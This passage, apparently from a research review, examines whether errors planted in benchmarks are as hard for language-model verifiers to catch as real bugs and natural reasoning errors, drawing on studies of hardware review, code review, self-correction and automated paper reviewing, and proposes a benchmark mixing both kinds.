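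The size of the gap is uncertain. Mahmud's significance test treats the 504 comparisons as independent, but all twelve models reviewed the same 42 designs, so a few difficult designs could account for many of the misses.

The gap also depends on the kind of mutant. In the full set of 50 mutants, the models missed 5% of those that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional, close to the rate for real bugs, but only 0.8% of the others. A benchmark maker could narrow the gap by choosing mutations that are harder to detect.

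Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to detect because they change a single visible symbol, whereas a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. The experiment can't confirm this, because both the fault and the code around it differ between the two versions. Copying each real fault into the correct module where possible, then repeating the review, would separate the two explanations.

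Mahmud doesn't report how many faults each real module contains. If some contain several, the models had more chances to flag those modules, so the comparison understates how much harder each real fault is to catch. For illustration, suppose every real module had two faults and the models caught each independently with the same probability. To miss both 5.6% of the time, they would have to miss each one about 24% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a mutant. Accounting for extra faults in the real modules would therefore make the mutants look less realistic.

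### Wrong labels and wrong reasons

A module can fail a test without having a bug. Mahmud started with 120 designs and found six whose "buggy" module did the same thing as the correct one. Three of these modules contained explicit time delays that made their output too late for the simulated clock. The other three failed because of how the simulator handles the start of a run.

The models accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 reviews, and the benchmark counted each acceptance as a missed bug. These acceptances made up half of all the apparent misses, so removing the six modules cut the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. Most models also appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one specially trained code generator, and all of those apparent misses came from the three modules with delays. Without this audit, real bugs would have looked harder to catch than they are.

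Zhu and Ranawat found a similar problem when they tested repairs. GPT-5.5 repaired 79 faulty modules using the specification, and 64.6% of the repairs passed a simulation that compared outputs starting at the first clock cycle. When the comparison skipped that cycle, 98.7% passed.

Mahmud then checked whether the tested models flagged buggy modules for the right reason. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the explanations for all 1,309 correct detections in the main set, Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements, and a person checked the 50 explanations labelled false. The tested models had named the real defect in 94% of cases. Counting only these cases lowers the average detection rate from 95.7% to 90.2%.

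Most models flagged only slightly more buggy modules than they correctly explained, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% and correctly explained only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that had the wrong kind of reset, but the error they reported was a legal piece of syntax. The audit didn't include the modules with planted bugs, so it is unclear whether the gap between real and planted bugs would grow or shrink if only correct explanations counted.

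### Why a code-review score fell from 0.847 to 0.066

A study of ordinary software found a far larger gap. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, had five models review 100 code changes with planted bugs and 50 changes from real bug fixes in well-known open-source projects. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. The other four models' scores were 94% to 99% lower on the real bugs than on the planted ones.

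The two sets of changes differ in several ways at once.

The typical planted change had 5 lines, and the typical real one had 117. Kumar and colleagues call size the dominant predictor of the score, but their data can't separate the effect of size from the effect of being planted or real, because no planted change was longer than 40 lines and 48 of the 50 real ones were longer than 50. Haiku scored higher on changes of 10 to 50 lines (0.800) than on changes of fewer than 10 (0.657).

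The planted bugs came from 13 rules applied to eight code templates. Many were textbook mistakes, such as a database query that an attacker can hijack or a missing check for an empty value. Models' training data probably contains thousands of examples of each.

The answer key for a planted bug is the edit itself. For real changes, the researchers counted each block of lines that the fix removed or altered as the location of a bug. They acknowledge that some of these edits may have been cleanup rather than repairs, in which case a reviewer who correctly ignored those blocks lost marks. The paper also doesn't say whether the models saw each fix as merged or in reverse. If they saw it as merged, the new code was already correct and there was little to flag.

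The real changes each had more labelled problems on average than the planted ones, but this explains only part of the fall in Haiku's F1 to 0.066. Each of the 100 planted changes had one bug. Haiku's hits and misses over all 150 changes add up to 336 labelled problems, so the 50 real changes had about 236, or nearly five each. Haiku made an average of two reports per real change. Even if every report had matched a different label, its recall would have been about 42% and its F1 about 0.6.

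The same paper contains evidence that 0.066 is not a typical score for real code. Kumar and colleagues also ran Haiku on an independent benchmark of 50 real changes, for which people had chosen 136 comments that a good reviewer should make. Haiku's F1 on that benchmark was 0.364. The two benchmarks differed in their code, scoring and source of labels, and the different source of labels may account for much of the higher score.

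The hardware comparison is better evidence about planted errors than the code-review study because it holds the design fixed. The code-review study shows that results on short, tidy examples can be poor predictors of results on long, messy ones, but errors planted in long, messy changes might also have been hard to find.

### Errors that a model made itself

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach three small models to catch their own mistakes. They trained the models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplication problems or small sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of these solutions, they planted one to four errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step.

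They then gave each trained model the start of a solution, cut off just after an error, and checked whether it flagged the error in its next step. Some of the errors were planted, and others were natural errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
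| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |

For multiplication, the models had trained on planted errors much like their own, so a difference between planted and natural errors probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers collected 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 planted versions of each faulty step. For 95% to 99% of the natural errors, the planted versions included the exact wrong step.

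The injected errors differed from a model's own in location, because Wu and colleagues placed them at random, whereas a model makes errors where it assigns a high probability to the wrong step. Even when Qwen2.5 recognised a multiplication error, it often failed to correct it, and a quarter of its failed corrections repeated the original mistake.

This result matters for testing because a verifier trained on planted errors can do very well on new errors from the same generator and still miss natural ones. A benchmark therefore shouldn't use the generator that produced the verifier's training data.

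The result is much weaker evidence about a general-purpose verifier that was never trained on the benchmark's kind of error. The drop in recognition combines the effect of moving from planted to natural errors with the usual loss when a model is tested on data unlike its training data. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The paper doesn't report how often they flagged a mistake after a correct step, so they may have recognised some of the errors by chance.

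Who appears to have made an error also matters. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, then checked whether the model went on to reach the right final answer. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

On grade-school problems with planted errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was presented as the user's and 65.5% when it was presented as the model's own. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was about 33% (1 − 65.5/97.4). The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, while reasoning models had little or none.

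The error was worded identically in both conditions, so detection rates depend on how a benchmark presents the solution as well as on the error. Most benchmarks put the solution in the prompt as someone else's work, so their results may not apply to a model that checks its own work as it writes.

Tsui also tested models on their own errors that they had failed to correct. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is far below the rates for planted errors, but the test was bound to be harder because it included only errors that the model had already missed. Some failures probably reflect gaps in knowledge that presenting the errors differently would not fix.

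Natural errors by other models can be much easier to recover from. When Tsui gave Claude Sonnet 4 natural errors from PRM800K, it reached the right answer in 87.7% of cases. The difficulty of a natural error therefore depends on which model made it and which model is checking it.

### Planted errors that reviewers miss

Planted errors aren't always easy to find. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used a language model to plant errors in the logic of research papers. The model listed a paper's results, the conclusions drawn from them and its main findings. It then broke a link between them and edited every passage the change affected. One paper had reported that a system beat text-only systems and earlier speech systems, and the altered version claimed the system beat all existing models. In another, the model lowered a score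 in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, so that the table no longer supported the conclusion.

These edits are closer to natural errors than a swapped operator is, because the rest of the paper is consistent with them. Dycke and Gurevych found that the edits had no significant effect on the reviews that automatic systems wrote.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested seven reviewing systems on 115 of these papers, each with one planted error. A system got credit if it mentioned the error among the paper's weaknesses. Their own system, which keeps a log of claims to check as it reads, found 27% of the errors. The others found 2% to 21%.

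Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions, about 2.6 per paper. Alharbi left in the evidence that contradicted each error so that a careful reader could find the error. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Neither noticed any reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show that it rises.

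When Alharbi told the models to check claims against results and figures, they detected 22.2% of the errors. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the task. A reviewer has many things to comment on, and may not check every number or may notice an error and leave it out. Fang and colleagues found cases where their system recorded the planted error in its log but omitted it from the final review. A verifier asked only whether a solution contains a mistake has nothing else to comment on.

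These studies show that a planted error can be hard to find when the text is long and the edit is consistent, but not that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Alharbi measured how many of the papers' original errors the same systems found. Both studies also used fairly small or old models, and current ones may do better.

When planted errors are simple slips, it is reasonable to conclude that a verifier that misses them will also miss natural errors. But some planting methods produce unusually difficult errors, and a verifier that misses those may still catch natural ones. In the software experiments by Andrews and colleagues, faults planted by hand were harder to detect than automatic mutants and probably harder than real faults too.

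### Do planted errors rank verifiers correctly?

A developer choosing between verifiers may not need an accurate detection rate. If planted errors are easier to catch than models' own errors by a similar amount for every verifier, they can still show which verifier is best. In software testing, Just and colleagues found that mutants (programs with planted faults) were useful for comparing test suites even though many real faults had no matching mutant.

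We can rank Mahmud's twelve models by accuracy on the 42 designs, first with real bugs and then with mutants. The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.95, where 1 means they are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated. However, half of the modules in each run were the same correct ones, and the models differ mainly in how many of those they reject, so most of this agreement comes from the shared correct modules.

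If we rank the models only by the number of bugs they missed, the correlation between their rankings on real and planted bugs falls to about 0.2. Without Llama 3.3 70B, which missed the most bugs of both kinds, it is slightly below zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one planted bug and no real ones, while o4-mini missed three real bugs and no planted ones. With so few misses per model, chance could produce such a result, so these data don't show whether planted bugs can be used to rank verifiers correctly by detection. They do show that overall accuracy on the two kinds of bugs can correlate highly even when the numbers of missed bugs don't.

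The code-review study has fewer models but larger differences between them.

| Model | F1 on planted bugs | Rank | F1 on real bugs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 1 | 0.066 | 1 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 2 | 0.007 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 3 | 0.050 | 2 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 4 | 0.008 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 5 | 0.038 | 3 |

Haiku comes first on both sets, but Minimax falls from second place to last, and the rank correlation is only 0.3. Kumar and colleagues call the rankings stable because they compare the planted set with a combined set in which two thirds of the changes have planted bugs.

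Minimax's fall may be due mostly to its making fewer reports, and have little to do with how well it recognises bugs. It made 0.8 reports per planted change but only 0.5 per real one, while Haiku's rate rose from 0.9 to 2.0. Models that report equally often on short examples can report at very different rates on long ones, which changes their ranking.

Tsui's results are the closest evidence from mathematics. Models with a large blind spot on planted errors in grade-school solutions also tended to have one on the genuine errors from PRM800K, but the correlation was only moderate. The blind spot measures the effect of who appears to have made the error, so two models with the same blind spot could still differ greatly in how many errors they catch.

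Comparing a verifier's score on PRMBench, which has injected errors, with its score on ProcessBench wouldn't show whether injected errors stand in for the errors models make, because the two benchmarks also differ in their problems and scoring. Injected errors seem able to separate very weak verifiers from strong ones, but there is little evidence that they can rank strong verifiers correctly.

### Testing on both kinds of error

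A benchmark could test this directly by including, for each problem, a correct solution, a copy of that solution with one injected error, and a flawed solution that a model wrote unaided. It would give separate detection rates for injected and natural errors, because a combined rate would depend on the proportion of each in the benchmark.

The planted errors would show how detection varies with error type and position, and provide reliable labels for localisation. The natural errors would show whether the overall detection rate is realistic. People agree much better on whether a solution is flawed than on where its first error is, so the makers could avoid the hardest labelling by using the natural solutions only to measure detection. They would still need to estimate how many root errors each natural solution contains.

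The natural solutions should come from several models, including some related to the verifiers under test. Otherwise the benchmark could miss the weakness Wu and colleagues found, where a model fails to recognise the kind of error it tends to make. None of the twelve reviewers in Mahmud's study came from the Qwen family, whose models had written the real bugs.

Such a benchmark would need about 380 errors of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 1.8% and 5.6% for a single verifier. Mahmud had 42 per model. Fewer than 380 would be enough if the gap were wider, which is likely on harder material.

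In Mahmud's data, the miss rate for real bugs was 11.9 percentage points higher than for mutants with Llama 3.3 70B, but 2.4 points lower with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the gap varies by verifier, developers would have to test each new verifier on both real bugs and mutants, rather than measure the gap once and subtract it from every score.

The natural errors would also go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers used to train other models, concludes that a verifier's errors shift as the model in training improves. It recommends measuring the verifier on that model's own output. Benchmark makers would therefore have to collect new natural errors as the solvers change, but could keep the planted ones to compare verifiers over time.
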